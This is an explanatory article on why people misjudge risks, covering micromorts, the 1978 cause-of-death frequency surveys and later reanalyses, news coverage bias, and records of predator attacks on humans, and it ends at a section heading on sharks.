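# Why people overestimate some risks, such as predator attacks, and how this affects risk-taking and decisions about technology

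## What it means to overestimate a risk

People often treat rare dangers as more threatening than the record of deaths and injuries supports, and common dangers as less threatening. For example, a swimmer may leave the water for fear of sharks and then drive home without worrying about a crash. Psychologists, economists and engineers have studied this pattern since the late 1960s under the name "risk perception", partly because people's fears affect how they travel, what they let their children do and which technologies they accept.

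In *Psychology of Security*, the security specialist Schneier (2007) compiled a table from other writers of the risks people tend to exaggerate. It includes spectacular, unfamiliar and man-made dangers, and anything that threatens one's children. The risks people play down are mostly common or voluntary. Schneier thought many of these tendencies looked quite reasonable. In his view, human intuition about danger is generally good and fails mainly in situations that arose too quickly for humans to adapt through evolution.

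Overestimation is a tendency with many exceptions, and the word is ambiguous. The swimmer might believe that sharks attack people often. She might know that they rarely do and be frightened anyway. Or she might be well informed and fairly calm, but still let the small chance of an attack decide whether she swims. A researcher would need different evidence for each of these claims.

### Base rates, exposure and the micromort

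In ordinary use, a risk is the possibility of something bad happening. Its size depends on how bad the outcome would be and how likely it is. Estimates of likelihood usually start from a base rate, which is how often a harm occurs in a given population over a given time or amount of exposure. Exposure is how much of an activity people do, such as miles driven or hours swum. Comparisons that ignore it can easily mislead. Cars kill more people than sharks do, but people spend far more time in cars than in the sea, so the death totals alone don't show whether an hour in the sea is safer than an hour on the road.

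Parachute sports show how much the denominator matters. USPA's *How Safe is Skydiving?*, from the United States Parachute Association, puts civilian skydiving deaths in the country at 16 in 2025, a year in which members reported 3.47 million jumps. BASE jumpers use a parachute to leap from a fixed object such as a building or a cliff. *BASE Jumping in the Lauterbrunnen Valley*, a study of accidents in one Swiss valley, counts 39 deaths over the ten years from 2007 to 2016, or about four a year. Going by deaths per year, American skydiving looks four times as deadly as BASE jumping in the valley. Dividing by jumps reverses the order:

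| Activity | Deaths | Jumps | Deaths per million jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skydiving, United States, 2025 | 16 | 3.47 million | 4.6 |
| BASE jumping, Lauterbrunnen, 2007–2016 | 39 | 50,000 to 200,000 | 195 to 780 |

The last column also gives the risk of a single jump in micromorts. A micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death, a unit that the decision analyst Ronald Howard introduced for comparing small risks. One skydive carries about 4.6 micromorts, and one BASE jump in the valley carries between 40 and 170 times as many. The average American in 2010 faced about 22 micromorts a day from all causes, including illness and old age.

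A BASE jumper's risk of death accumulates over repeated jumps. If each jump has a probability p of death, the chance of dying in n jumps is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is close to n × p when both the risk per jump and the total are small. *Comparison of the Personality Traits of Male and Female BASE Jumpers* cites estimates of 0.04% per jump (400 micromorts) and 1.7% per participant per year, which are consistent for a person who jumps a little over 40 times a year. *Injuries in extreme sports* puts the number of active BASE jumpers at around 3,000. At 1.7% a year, about 50 of them would die annually, far fewer than die of any common disease, but a participant who continued at that rate for ten years would have roughly a one-in-six chance of dying.

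Averaging the same deaths over a larger population can make the risk look negligible. Switzerland has more than eight million residents, so four deaths a year in the valley come to about half a micromort per resident per year. This average is correct, but it is too low for somebody standing on the cliff and too high for somebody who will never go near it.

These rates are also less certain than they look. Nobody knows how many BASE jumps people made in the valley, and that alone produces the fourfold range in the table. The skydiving rate divides all civilian deaths by only the jumps that members reported, so it may be slightly high. The gap between the two sports also depends on which harms are counted. *Injuries in extreme sports* reports a much smaller gap, five- to eightfold, for deaths and injuries combined. These uncertainties limit what one can call an overestimate. For example, guesses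 of 300 and 700 micromorts per BASE jump are both consistent with the record.

### Judged frequency, felt risk and decision weight

Judged frequency is a person's numerical estimate of how often a harm occurs. To show that these estimates are too high, a researcher has to compare them with a good count of the same harm, in the same population and over the same exposure. Even a good count can be out of date. In *The Impact of Extreme Events in Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Fox (2002) pointed out that the hijackings of September 11, 2001 might or might not have marked a real change in the danger of flying, since airports had also tightened their security. A passenger whose estimate was above the historical average was therefore not necessarily wrong, although Fox also cited evidence that people tend to overreact to a striking event when conditions are fairly stable.

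Felt risk is how risky something seems to a person. Researchers usually measure it with a rating scale. *Risk Perception and Affect* (2006) calls it "risk as feelings", an instinctive and intuitive way of dealing with danger, and contrasts it with a second way, "risk as analysis", which relies on logic and evidence. A rating of six out of seven isn't a number of deaths, so it can't be too high in the way that an estimate of 500 deaths can. But researchers can show that someone rates one activity as riskier than another when the order is reversed in the base rates, or even in the person's own estimates.

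Decision weight is how much influence a possible outcome has on a choice. The idea comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles. In an expected-value calculation, a loss of size x with probability p counts for p × x. In prospect theory, it counts for w(p) × v(x), where v(x) is how bad the loss is to that person and w(p) is the weight they give its probability. When p is small, people typically give it a weight greater than p.

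Evidence about decision weight has to come from people's choices, or from what they will pay, when the probability changes but the outcome stays the same. Otherwise a large payment may mean only that the person finds the outcome horrible. In *Probability Neglect*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2002) describes someone who pays $100 to remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $900. The expected loss is 90 cents, so this is very cautious, but caution alone isn't an error. If the same person would also pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of the same loss, they are making an error, because the probability is a hundred times lower and the payment is the same.

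People can also give a risk more or less weight in a decision without changing their estimate of its probability. Fox gives the example of an average skier, who faces about a 1 in 23,000 chance of dying in 15 hours on the slopes, or about 44 micromorts (one-in-a-million chances of death). Giving up the trip can be described as cutting that risk to zero, which sounds well worth doing. It can also be described as cutting the skier's yearly risk of accidental death from 345 to 301 in a million, which sounds like too small a benefit to justify losing a holiday.

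A person can get the frequency right and still be very afraid. In *Risk as Feelings*, Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) observe that many people strongly fear plane crashes while recognising that they are highly unlikely, and feel little about car accidents, which are likelier. They argue that feelings respond to things that play no part in calculating the odds, such as how vivid or immediate a danger is, and that feelings often prevail when the two conflict. Fox describes a friend, a student of legal decision making, who skipped a conference across the country in late 2001. The friend said he knew the probability of disaster was very low, but not knowing what it was bothered him. By contrast, Fox puts his own chance of dying in a car accident that year at about 1 in 6,000, or some 170 micromorts, and admits that he finds this less frightening when he is driving.

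Better statistics would do little to help any of these people, since they already know roughly how large the risk is. It is harder to say whether they are making a mistake. Sunstein notes that some people refuse to fly partly because they expect to be anxious on the plane. They would suffer that anxiety even on a safe flight, so skipping a trip to avoid several hours of it could be sensible. It looks less sensible if they drive instead, since driving is more dangerous.

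### Four terms

Availability is the idea that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, stressed that this usually works, because common things are easier to recall, but that it misleads when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall. They asked 152 people about five consonants, including K, that appear more often as the third letter of English words than as the first. For most of the five, 105 people said the first position was more common, presumably because it is easier to search memory by first letter.

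Gigerenzer (2006) uses "dread risk" narrowly, for an improbable event that kills many people at once, such as a large terrorist attack. Rating studies use "dread" more broadly, for a combination of fear, lack of control and potential for catastrophe. A shark attack can therefore score on fear and lack of control, even though it rarely involves more than one victim.

Sunstein uses the term "probability neglect" for reacting to how bad an outcome would be while taking little account of how likely it is. Large differences in the odds still affect what people do, but much less than standard theory predicts when strong emotions are involved.

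Worst-case thinking means basing a decision on the worst outcome one can imagine, regardless of its probability. Schneier (2010), in *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, argues that it can justify either side of a decision, since a nuclear plant might melt down and a country that doesn't build one might run out of power. Sunstein accepts that it is sometimes reasonable when nobody can assign probabilities.

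These ideas concern different errors. Availability mainly explains why people misjudge how often something happens, and dread concerns how risky it feels. Probability neglect appears when people choose or pay. Worst-case thinking also concerns choice, but a committee could adopt it as a deliberate policy even if its members knew the accurate probabilities and weren't afraid.

### How the research began

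Research on risk perception grew out of arguments about technology, especially nuclear power. In the 1960s, promoters of nuclear power expected the public to welcome it as a clean source of electricity that most experts considered safe. Many people did not, and engineers and officials wanted to know why. A common early explanation was that people lacked information and would change their minds once they had the facts.

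In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to estimate from existing records how much risk society accepts. He assumed that society had already reached a tolerable balance between the dangers and benefits of its activities, so the risks people lived with could be treated as the risks they found acceptable. He concluded that people accept risks about a thousand times greater from voluntary activities than from ones that others impose on them. This conclusion depends heavily on his assumption, but people may put up with a danger because they don't know about it or can't avoid it.

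*Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) commented on Starr's results and described the alternative of asking people directly through psychological surveys. Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein did this in the 1970s, and their rating studies found that people's sense of risk depended on more than the expected number of deaths. Tversky and Kahneman showed in the same years that ordinary habits of memory could lead intelligent people to misjudge frequencies. The public may therefore have disagreed with experts because it had the numbers wrong, or because it cared about things the numbers left out, such as who bore the danger and whether they had agreed to it. Both could be true of the same person. The first explanation was easier to check because governments already counted deaths by cause.

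## Surveys of how often people think each cause of death occurs

In the mid-1970s, psychologists in Eugene, Oregon, asked people to compare how often different causes of death occur and checked the answers against national records. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues reported the results in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978). The participants certainly made large mistakes, but it is much less clear that they made them because some causes of death are more dramatic than others, and most later surveys have found little sign of such an effect. Writers on risk have nevertheless cited the study ever since as proof that people overestimate dramatic dangers and underestimate dull ones.

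### The 1978 experiments

The study covered 41 causes of death, from smallpox, which had killed nobody in the United States since 1949, to a single entry for all disease, which killed about 1.7 million Americans a year. The others included tornadoes, botulism (a rare form of food poisoning), homicide, diabetes and two entries for animals. The researchers took death rates from official statistics for 1968 to 1973. They left out obscure causes and those whose death tolls varied widely from year to year. This was reasonable for a study that needed stable counts, but it excluded events such as major terrorist attacks and reactor accidents, whose risks critics most often accuse the public of exaggerating.

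In the first experiment, 111 University of Oregon students and 77 members of the local League of Women Voters judged 106 pairs of causes of death. The researchers chose the league because its members were among the best-informed people in town. For each pair, participants picked the cause more likely to kill a randomly chosen American in the next year, then estimated how many times more likely it was.

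The students picked correctly 71% of the time and the league members 77%. Both groups were usually right when one cause killed at least twice as many people as the other, with some large exceptions. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents, yet only 20% of the students and 23% of the league members chose stroke. On average, the students thought accidents killed 25 times as many people as strokes. The averages here are geometric means, which limit the effect of a few enormous guesses. Asthma killed more than 900 times as many people as botulism, but the students thought it killed one and a half times as many, and the league members about nine times. Lightning killed 52 times as many people as botulism, but most people in both groups thought botulism killed more.

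Participants who chose the right cause could also get the ratio badly wrong. Nearly everyone knew that motor vehicle accidents killed more people than diabetes. The true ratio was 1.4 to 1, but the students' average answer was 356 to 1 and the league members' was 100 to 1. Being well informed helped the league members choose the right cause more often, but their ratios weren't reliably closer to the truth than the students'.

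Comparing pairs has a drawback. If someone gets stroke and accidents the wrong way round, one can't tell whether they have too low a figure for stroke, too high a figure for accidents, or both. So the researchers asked another 74 people, recruited through the campus newspaper, to estimate the yearly number of American deaths from each cause. To give them a sense of scale, the researchers told 40 of them that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year and told the other 34 that electrocution killed 1,000. Both figures were close to the record. These are some of the average estimates, after the researchers had dropped four people with extreme answers:

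| Cause | Recorded deaths per year | Estimate by people told "50,000 motor vehicle deaths" | Estimate by people told "1,000 electrocutions" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 463 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 64 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 333 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 3,691 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 |
| All accidents | 112,750 | 86,537 | 91,285 |
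| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 4,737 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 |

People who had heard the larger reference figure gave higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes, often more than twice as high. The two groups agreed almost perfectly about how the causes compared, with a correlation of 0.98 between their estimates on a logarithmic scale, but they disagreed about how many people each cause killed. One group slightly overestimated deaths from lightning and the other underestimated them, so a survey like this can't settle whether Americans overestimate these deaths. The answer depends on which true fact the researcher mentions first. Both groups put deaths from botulism far above the recorded number, so the conclusion that people overestimate them is more secure.

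### Two patterns of error

One of the two biases Lichtenstein and colleagues described was a compression of the scale, in which people overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. Estimates went from too high to too low at about 800 deaths a year in the group given the 50,000 figure, and at around 250 in the other group.

The other bias affected particular causes. The researchers drew a smooth curve through the estimates to capture the compression. Estimates for botulism, tornadoes, floods, homicide, accidents and cancer lay well above the curve, while those for asthma, tuberculosis, diabetes, stomach cancer, stroke and heart disease lay below it. The researchers called the first group "sensational" and the second "quiet killers".

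Homicide appears on the list of overestimated causes even though participants underestimated it, putting it at 8,441 or 3,691 deaths a year when the true figure was 18,860. It counts as overestimated only relative to the curve, because people underestimated other common causes by even more. In the group with the 50,000 figure, the estimate for homicide was about twice what the curve predicted but less than half the true number.

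The researchers' main explanation was availability, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and they thought newspapers might supply many of those examples. They checked the local daily paper for alternate months of 1975 and found no reported deaths from 19 of the 41 causes, including diabetes and breast cancer. The paper reported 9.6 times as many homicides as suicides, although suicide was more common. Causes with more deaths reported in the paper tended to lie further above the curve, with a correlation of just under 0.6.

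They also offered two explanations that don't depend on the cause of death being dramatic. Students are young, so they may know several people who have died in car crashes but nobody who has died of a stroke. Asthma and smallpox vaccination are common and usually not fatal, so people who think of them may mostly think of survivors.

Thirty students who were warned about the influence of vivid examples did no better than people without the warning. The researchers had told them that earlier participants made large errors, explained how publicity and memorable cases could mislead them, and asked them not to let this happen. The researchers also showed students 19 badly misjudged pairs with the average answer from the earlier experiment, and asked them to improve on it. Among students who also read an explanation of the likely biases, 53.8% of answers were closer to the truth than the old average,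 compared with 52.4% among those who did not.

The failure isn't strong evidence for or against availability, because a general warning about bias doesn't tell people roughly how far off their estimates are, which they need to know to correct them. A student who accepts that newspapers neglect diabetes still doesn't know whether it kills 2,000 people a year or 40,000.

### How noisy knowledge compresses the scale

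Compression can arise without any special fear of rare events. Someone may have only a vague idea of how many people a particular cause kills, but a fair sense of how many a typical cause kills. A reasonable guess would fall between the two numbers, and it should be closer to the typical one the less they trust their information about the particular cause.

It is easiest to see what this does on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the number of deaths by ten. Say that the typical cause kills 1,000 people a year and the person gives equal weight to the typical value and to what they have heard, which happens to be accurate. Then:

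log₁₀(judged deaths) = ½ × log₁₀(true deaths) + ½ × log₁₀(1,000)

The formula averages the logarithm of the actual number of deaths with 3, the logarithm of 1,000. For a cause that kills 10 people, the logarithm is 1, the average is 2, and the person's estimate is 100. For a cause that kills 316,000, the logarithm is 5.5, the average is 4.25, and the estimate is about 18,000. The first estimate is ten times too high and the second about eighteen times too low. The estimate is correct only for a cause that kills exactly 1,000. It depends only on the number of deaths, not on whether the cause is a tornado or a kidney disease.

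In this simple model, people overestimate causes that kill fewer people than the typical cause and underestimate those that kill more, which may help explain the effect of the reference figures. People told about 50,000 car deaths answered roughly as if a typical cause killed 800 people, and people told about 1,000 electrocutions answered as if it killed 250. Neither group knew more about botulism or stroke, but they had different ideas of a normal number of deaths.

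Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser made a related statistical argument in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*. They told 45 people in Berlin that about 850,000 people died in Germany each year, then asked them to estimate how many died from each of the same 41 causes. When they plotted the estimates against the true figures, they saw the familiar pattern, in which people overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. The pattern reversed when they used the estimates to predict the true figures. Causes that people thought were rare tended to kill more people than they estimated, and causes they thought were common tended to kill fewer.

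Both results can hold for the same data because the estimates are scattered. Some of the causes that a person gives very high numbers are ranked that high partly because the person erred upward, so the true numbers are lower on average. This is regression toward the mean, which also makes the children of very tall parents a little shorter than their parents on average. If people had squeezed every estimate toward 1,000 exactly as in the formula above, reversing the analysis would have made no difference, and a cause they judged to kill 100 people would still kill 10. The reversal in the results suggests that much of the apparent bias is random error.

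Hertwig and colleagues tested how well random error could explain people's mistakes when choosing the more common of two causes of death. For each of the 106 pairs, they used the spread of people's numerical estimates to predict how many would pick the rarer cause. The predicted and actual proportions had a correlation of 0.84, and in 77% of pairs the predicted proportion was higher than the actual one.

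Random error didn't explain everything, because the two curves weren't quite mirror images. The researchers thought the difference might reflect a reluctance to write down very large numbers. Lichtenstein's group had some evidence against that idea, since students who compared how often common English words appear in print had no trouble with ratios in the thousands. Estimates also can't go below zero, which matters most for the rarest causes. Seven of the causes averaged zero deaths in Germany, so any positive guess was an overestimate.

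People disagree about how harshly to judge these errors. Hertwig and colleagues quote Sunstein's conclusion that people make "huge blunders" about which risks kill many people and which kill few. Across their own three lists of risks, which also covered cancers and infectious diseases, the typical error was about a factor of three. Earlier researchers had found errors of the same size when people guessed the populations of countries. An error that large is serious when deciding how much to spend on a disease, but it looks like ordinary ignorance about large numbers, and people who make it need facts more than reassurance.

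### Testing whether drama matters

Compression doesn't explain why people would rank homicide above diabetes, because pulling every estimate toward the same value leaves the order unchanged. Random error could swap a few causes, but it shouldn't raise dramatic causes more than others. The claim that people overestimate dramatic causes therefore needs its own test, which the 1978 study didn't include. The researchers saw which causes lay above the curve and then observed that they seemed sensational.

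Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, ran the missing test. He searched the articles that had cited the original study by April 2023 and asked other researchers for unpublished data. He found two later studies that had measured both people's estimates and media coverage for the same list of causes. These were the Berlin study and *How Do People Judge Risks* (Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann, 2012), which surveyed 85 students in Switzerland.

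Pachur first used the original researchers' remarks to class 22 causes of death as dramatic and 17 as undramatic. He left suicide and pregnancy-related deaths unclassified. He also asked 250 Americans to rate how dramatic they found each cause on a scale from 1 to 9, and their ratings agreed fairly well with his classification.

He then ranked the causes separately by actual deaths, by participants' estimates of deaths, and by media coverage. A cause counted as overestimated if it ranked higher in the estimates than in the death records, and as overreported if it ranked higher in media coverage than in the records. He used ranks because the raw numbers are extremely uneven, with a handful of causes accounting for most deaths.

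Pachur reported the results as Bayes factors. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. Here a value of 6 means that the results are six times as probable if drama makes a difference as they are if it doesn't. A value of 0.2 means that they are five times as probable if it makes no difference. Values between about a third and three are too close to 1 to support either side. Using the ratings from the 250 Americans, he found:

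| Survey | Bayes factor for drama and media coverage | Bayes factor for drama and people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1978 | 28,120 | 6.2 |
| Germany, 2005 | 62 | 0.14 |
| Switzerland, 2012 | 19,907 | 0.07 |
| All three together | 210,914 | 0.20 |

The media gave far too much attention to dramatic causes in all three countries. The original American data gave moderate evidence that people also overestimated these causes, but the later surveys gave moderate to strong evidence that drama made no difference to people's estimates. Pachur estimated that, on a list of 41 causes, the media placed dramatic ones about ten ranks too high relative to undramatic ones. People's estimates placed them about one rank too high, and the uncertainty range included zero.

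His classification of the causes gave much the same results as the ratings, but it deserves less weight because he based it partly on remarks about which causes the 1978 participants had overestimated. For example, he counted botulism as dramatic because the original researchers had called it sensational while listing it among the most overestimated causes. This makes an effect of drama easier to find in the 1978 data than in other data. The ratings avoid this problem because they came from people who hadn't seen the estimates.

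The phrase "unbiased minds" in Pachur's subtitle is stronger than his full results support. He also found eight datasets in which researchers had collected estimates but hadn't measured media coverage. With these added, the Bayes factor was 0.40 for the classification and 0.67 for the ratings, both too close to 1 to be informative. The ratings also had a small positive effect that was distinguishable from zero. People may slightly exaggerate dramatic causes when they estimate deaths, but any such effect is far smaller than the skew in media coverage, and researchers haven't found it reliably outside the original study.

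Pachur's test compares ranks, so it can show whether people put dramatic causes in the wrong order, but not whether they have the right number of deaths in mind for any of them. If someone multiplied all their estimates by ten, every cause would keep its rank and the test would detect no error. It would also miss the error of someone who thought tornadoes killed 1,500 people a year instead of 90, provided that they overestimated the neighbouring causes as well. In the 1978 data, homicide was thirteenth by recorded deaths and eighth by participants' estimates, so participants ranked it too high, even though their estimate was less than half the true number.

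### Deaths among people one knows

People rank causes of death by frequency far better than chance, and Pachur's analysis suggests that they draw on deaths among people they know. In two of the three surveys, participants or a similar group had reported how many deaths from each cause they knew of among family, friends and acquaintances. In the American survey, they had rated whether they knew anybody who had died that way. Causes with more such deaths received higher estimates, even after Pachur allowed for how common each cause was. The Bayes factor for this link was about 120. For a link between media coverage and estimates it was 0.17, which is evidence against one.

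Judging how common a cause of death is by recalling deaths among family and friends is a form of availability, but it is less prone to distortion than relying on headlines. Editors select deaths for being unusual, while people tend to remember the death of a relative or friend whether the cause was a heart attack or a plane crash. A person's circle is therefore a small sample of the population, though not a random one.

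Hertwig and colleagues found that the number of deaths people recalled in their social circles matched the national ranking of the 41 causes quite well, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Mentions in the German press matched that ranking almost as well (0.74), but they were less accurate than recall for types of cancer (0.44, compared with 0.61 for recall) and infectious diseases (0.23, compared with 0.43). The researchers also compared several models of how people judge which of two risks is more common. A model in which people count cases among their acquaintances fit the choices about as well as one in which they know the true frequencies but pull them toward the average. Both fit better than models based on press mentions or on how quickly people recognised a disease's name. Because two quite different processes fit about equally well, it is somewhat unclear how people make these judgments.

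In the Swiss survey, Pachur and colleagues compared personal and media sources more directly by asking each student how many deaths from each cause they could recall from their own social circle, and how many from news, films and novels. The number recalled from the social circle was the best predictor of students' estimates of how common each cause was. After the researchers accounted for that number and the students' feelings of dread, the number recalled from the media did not detectably improve the predictions.

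There were exceptions. The students recalled an average of 80 homicides from the media and no deaths from asthma. They estimated that each killed 50 people a year in Switzerland, when homicide actually killed about 67 and asthma 145. Pachur and colleagues accept that media coverage may have raised homicide's position in this case. But the students still slightly underestimated the number of homicides, even though they recalled more of them than happened in a year.

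Most of the participants were young female students at one university, and the researchers didn't vary what they remembered to see whether their estimates would change. The approach is also limited because most people don't know anyone who has died of botulism or in a tornado. Recalled deaths favoured one cause over the other in only about 31 of the 106 pairs. Students chose correctly 75% of the time in those pairs, compared with 61% in the rest.

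Hardly anybody has lost a friend to a wild animal or a nuclear accident, which are among the dangers people seem to fear most. People have to judge how common such deaths are in some other way, and the Swiss data suggest that they sometimes rely on dread. About a third of the students fitted best with a model in which they first thought of people they knew and turned to their feelings of dread only if that didn't settle the matter. Another third fitted a model that combined the two from the start. So fear may well influence frequency estimates for the rarest harms, even if it has little effect across a list made up largely of diseases and ordinary accidents.

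Dread also mattered more when the researchers asked the students how much public money the government should spend to prevent a single death from each cause. Dread was the best predictor of these amounts, whereas deaths in the students' own circles had been the best predictor of their estimates of how common each cause was. The students would have spent a median of 50,000 Swiss francs to prevent a death from leukaemia and 6,000 to prevent a suicide, even though they correctly thought that suicide was more common. Such a preference may be hard to defend, but it isn't a mistake about how often either kind of death occurs.

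### What the news covers

News coverage remains heavily skewed toward dramatic deaths. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared deaths in the United States in 2023 with articles from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the Fox News website. It covered 15 causes: the 12 leading ones plus homicide, drug overdoses and terrorism. Heart disease caused 29% of the deaths. Heart disease and cancer together caused 56% of the deaths but received 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism received more than half. In the *New York Times*, homicide's share of articles was 43 times its share of deaths, and terrorism's was over 18,000 times. The three outlets chose similar causes to cover despite their very different politics.

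The ratio for terrorism needs some care because terrorists killed only 16 people in the United States that year, out of more than two million deaths from the 15 causes. With the same coverage and 160 deaths, the ratio would have been about 1,800. The methods document for the comparison, *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (Acisu, 2025), explains that the count included any article that repeatedly used certain keywords. It included stories about terrorism in conflicts, so articles about attacks in other countries could be compared with American deaths. The keywords for homicide included "assault" and "shooting", which many people survive, and stories about insulin prices counted toward diabetes. The gap between heart disease and homicide is too wide for these problems to plausibly explain all of it, and Acisu got similar results from a collection of more than 200 American news sources.

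The skew in news coverage is also long-standing. In *Death in the news*, Isch compared coverage of 14 risks from 1999 to 2020. He used 823,406 articles, according to Gardiner and Allan in *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death*. He found one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease, one for every three homicides, and 36 for every death from terrorism. Changes in the number of deaths explained only about 2% of the changes in coverage, so newspaper readers could have learned almost nothing about whether cancer, for example, was becoming more or less deadly.

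Distorted news coverage of deaths doesn't necessarily give readers an equally distorted picture of how people die, because readers know that newspapers print what is unusual. They can read about a murder every day without supposing that murder kills more people than heart disease. If people allow for how newspapers choose stories, and rely more on what has happened to those around them, their estimates can be only slightly distorted even when the news is very distorted.

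News may have more influence on how worried people are. Our World in Data cites a 2024 survey by the American pollster Pew Research Center about crime affecting the respondents or their families. Among people who often got news about local crime, 33% were extremely concerned, compared with 19% of those who sometimes did and 10% of those who rarely did. The survey measured felt risk, since nobody had to estimate the number of crimes. It doesn't show that the news caused the concern, because people in dangerous neighbourhoods have good reason both to worry and to follow local crime, and anxious people may seek out crime stories wherever they live.

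Some evidence suggests that people's errors do match the emphasis of the news when they are asked how frequencies have changed. In 23 of 27 Gallup surveys since 1993, according to Our World in Data, most Americans said there was more crime than the year before, although crime rates fell a great deal over the period. Personal experience is probably a poor guide to such changes. Someone can notice that three relatives have died of heart disease and none has been murdered, but few people know enough crime victims to tell whether the national rate has risen or fallen since last year.

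## Records of animal attacks, and what people believe about them

Wild predators kill very few people in rich countries. They kill many more in parts of South Asia and Africa, where deaths are poorly recorded, and they were a real danger to at least some hunter-gatherers within living memory. A fear that is exaggerated in Oregon can be sensible in a village in the mangroves of Bengal. Researchers have asked people how much they fear animals more often than how many people they think animals kill, so there is less evidence that people's estimates are wrong than one might expect.

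### Predators and foraging peoples

One of the few counts of animal attacks on a foraging people is of python attacks on the Agta, hunter-gatherers in the Philippine rainforest. The anthropologist Thomas Headland lived among them for 24 years and began interviewing them about reticulated pythons in 1976. These snakes can grow longer than seven metres, and an adult Agta weighed about 44 kilograms. Yong's *Meet the Agta* (2011) reports that Headland checked the stories with different witnesses in case of tall tales. Pythons had attacked 26% of the men and 2% of the women, who spent less time in the forest. HealthDay's *Snakes make your skin crawl* gives the sample as 58 men and 62 women, so about 15 men and one woman had been attacked.

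Pythons killed six Agta in 39 years, including two children whom one snake ate on the same night. The whole population was about 600, so the yearly risk of death was roughly:

6 ÷ (600 × 39) ≈ 0.00026

This is about 260 micromorts a year, roughly one and a half times the 170 that Fox gave as his own risk of dying in a car. The figure is rough, because the population probably changed over the four decades, and chance could easily have produced three deaths or ten instead of six with the same underlying danger. The Agta also had machetes and shotguns, and people without iron weapons would presumably have lost more fights. Headland and his co-author, the herpetologist Harry Greene, were careful about the comparison with prehistory, conceding that the Agta of that period were "in no general sense primitive" (quoted in Mongabay's *Giant snakes commonly attacked modern hunter-gatherers in Philippines*,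 2011).

By contrast, Hill, Hurtado and Walker (2007), in *High adult mortality among Hiwi hunter-gatherers*, found no deaths from predators among 313 with recorded causes. The Hiwi hunted and gathered on the plains of Venezuela, where anacondas, caimans and piranhas had attacked people and jaguars lived nearby. If predators had caused 1% of Hiwi deaths, the chance of finding none among 313 would have been only about 4%. The true share was therefore probably below 1%, unless predators caused some of the deaths whose cause nobody knew.

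Other people were far more dangerous to the Hiwi than animals were. Before peaceful contact with outsiders in 1960, war and homicide caused 36% of adult deaths. Even decades later, men took weapons or stood guard when their families relieved themselves in the bush, because they feared human attackers. Among the Ache of Paraguay before contact, violence caused about 55% of deaths and disease about 20%. The remaining deaths, roughly a quarter, were from childbirth, old age and all accidents, including those involving animals.

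Even the Agta risk was small compared with the other risks foragers faced. Hill and colleagues put adult mortality among the Ache and two African foraging peoples, the Hadza and the !Kung, at 1.1 to 1.3% a year, or 11,000 to 13,000 micromorts. The Agta risk of 260 micromorts is only about 2% of that. Deaths at that rate could still matter a good deal to evolution over thousands of generations, especially if a little more caution would have prevented many of them. But these records don't support the idea that predators were usually a main cause of death among recent hunter-gatherers.

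### Large carnivores today

In *A worldwide perspective on large carnivore attacks on humans* (2023), Bombieri, Penteriani and colleagues collected records of 5,440 attacks by 12 species of cats, bears and dogs between 1950 and 2019. They drew on their own datasets, published research and news reports, and counted only attacks that caused injury or death. Sloth bears, which live in South Asia, made the most attacks (1,337), followed by tigers (1,047), while cougars made 135. Where the outcome was known, 32% of attacks were fatal, but the proportion was 65% for big cats, 49% for wolves and coyotes, and 9% for bears. Most bears were defending themselves, their cubs or their food, while cats and wolves were more often hunting.

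About 85% of the fatal attacks happened in lower-income countries, where 89% of victims were working at the time, for example herding livestock, fishing or gathering firewood and other forest products. In rich countries, the largest group of victims were people outdoors for recreation. Herders often can't avoid bear country as easily as hikers can. *Brown bear and Persian leopard attacks on humans in Iran* (Parchizadeh and Belant, 2021) found 83 attacks and six deaths in government reports for 2012 to 2020, and the typical victim was a man tending livestock in daylight.

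A species that hunts people in one region can be almost harmless in another. Bombieri's group found only 25 wolf attacks in Europe and North America over 70 years, and most of the unprovoked ones were by wolves that had become used to getting food from people. In India, they found at least 300 attacks in which wolves were hunting people. Most tiger attacks in the Sundarbans, the mangrove forest on the Bay of Bengal, were predatory, while most in Russia were in self-defence.

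The worldwide total is certainly too low. The dataset contains 1,630 deaths, or about 23 a year, whereas *The Fear of Wolves*, a 2002 review by Linnell, Andersen and colleagues, put the number of people killed by large carnivores at hundreds a year. Bombieri and colleagues acknowledge that they are missing many attacks by lions, leopards and tigers, the species most likely to kill. They found that reported attacks had risen over time, especially in poorer countries. They tried to account for better reporting by adjusting for internet access, but it is hard to know how much of the rise is real when so many deaths go unreported in newspapers.

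They also left out rabid animals, which makes a large difference for wolves. Linnell's later survey found reliable reports of 489 victims between 2002 and 2020, and most of the attacks involved rabid wolves. Leaving these out makes sense in a study of normal wolf behaviour, but not for a villager deciding whether to be afraid. In The Wildlife Society's *Report documents wolf attacks around the world*, Linnell explains how people came to understate the danger that old legends had exaggerated. Twentieth-century researchers found that wolf attacks were extremely rare, with various exceptions, but people gradually forgot the exceptions and came to believe that "wolves never killed anybody".

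### Sharks, per resident and per hour

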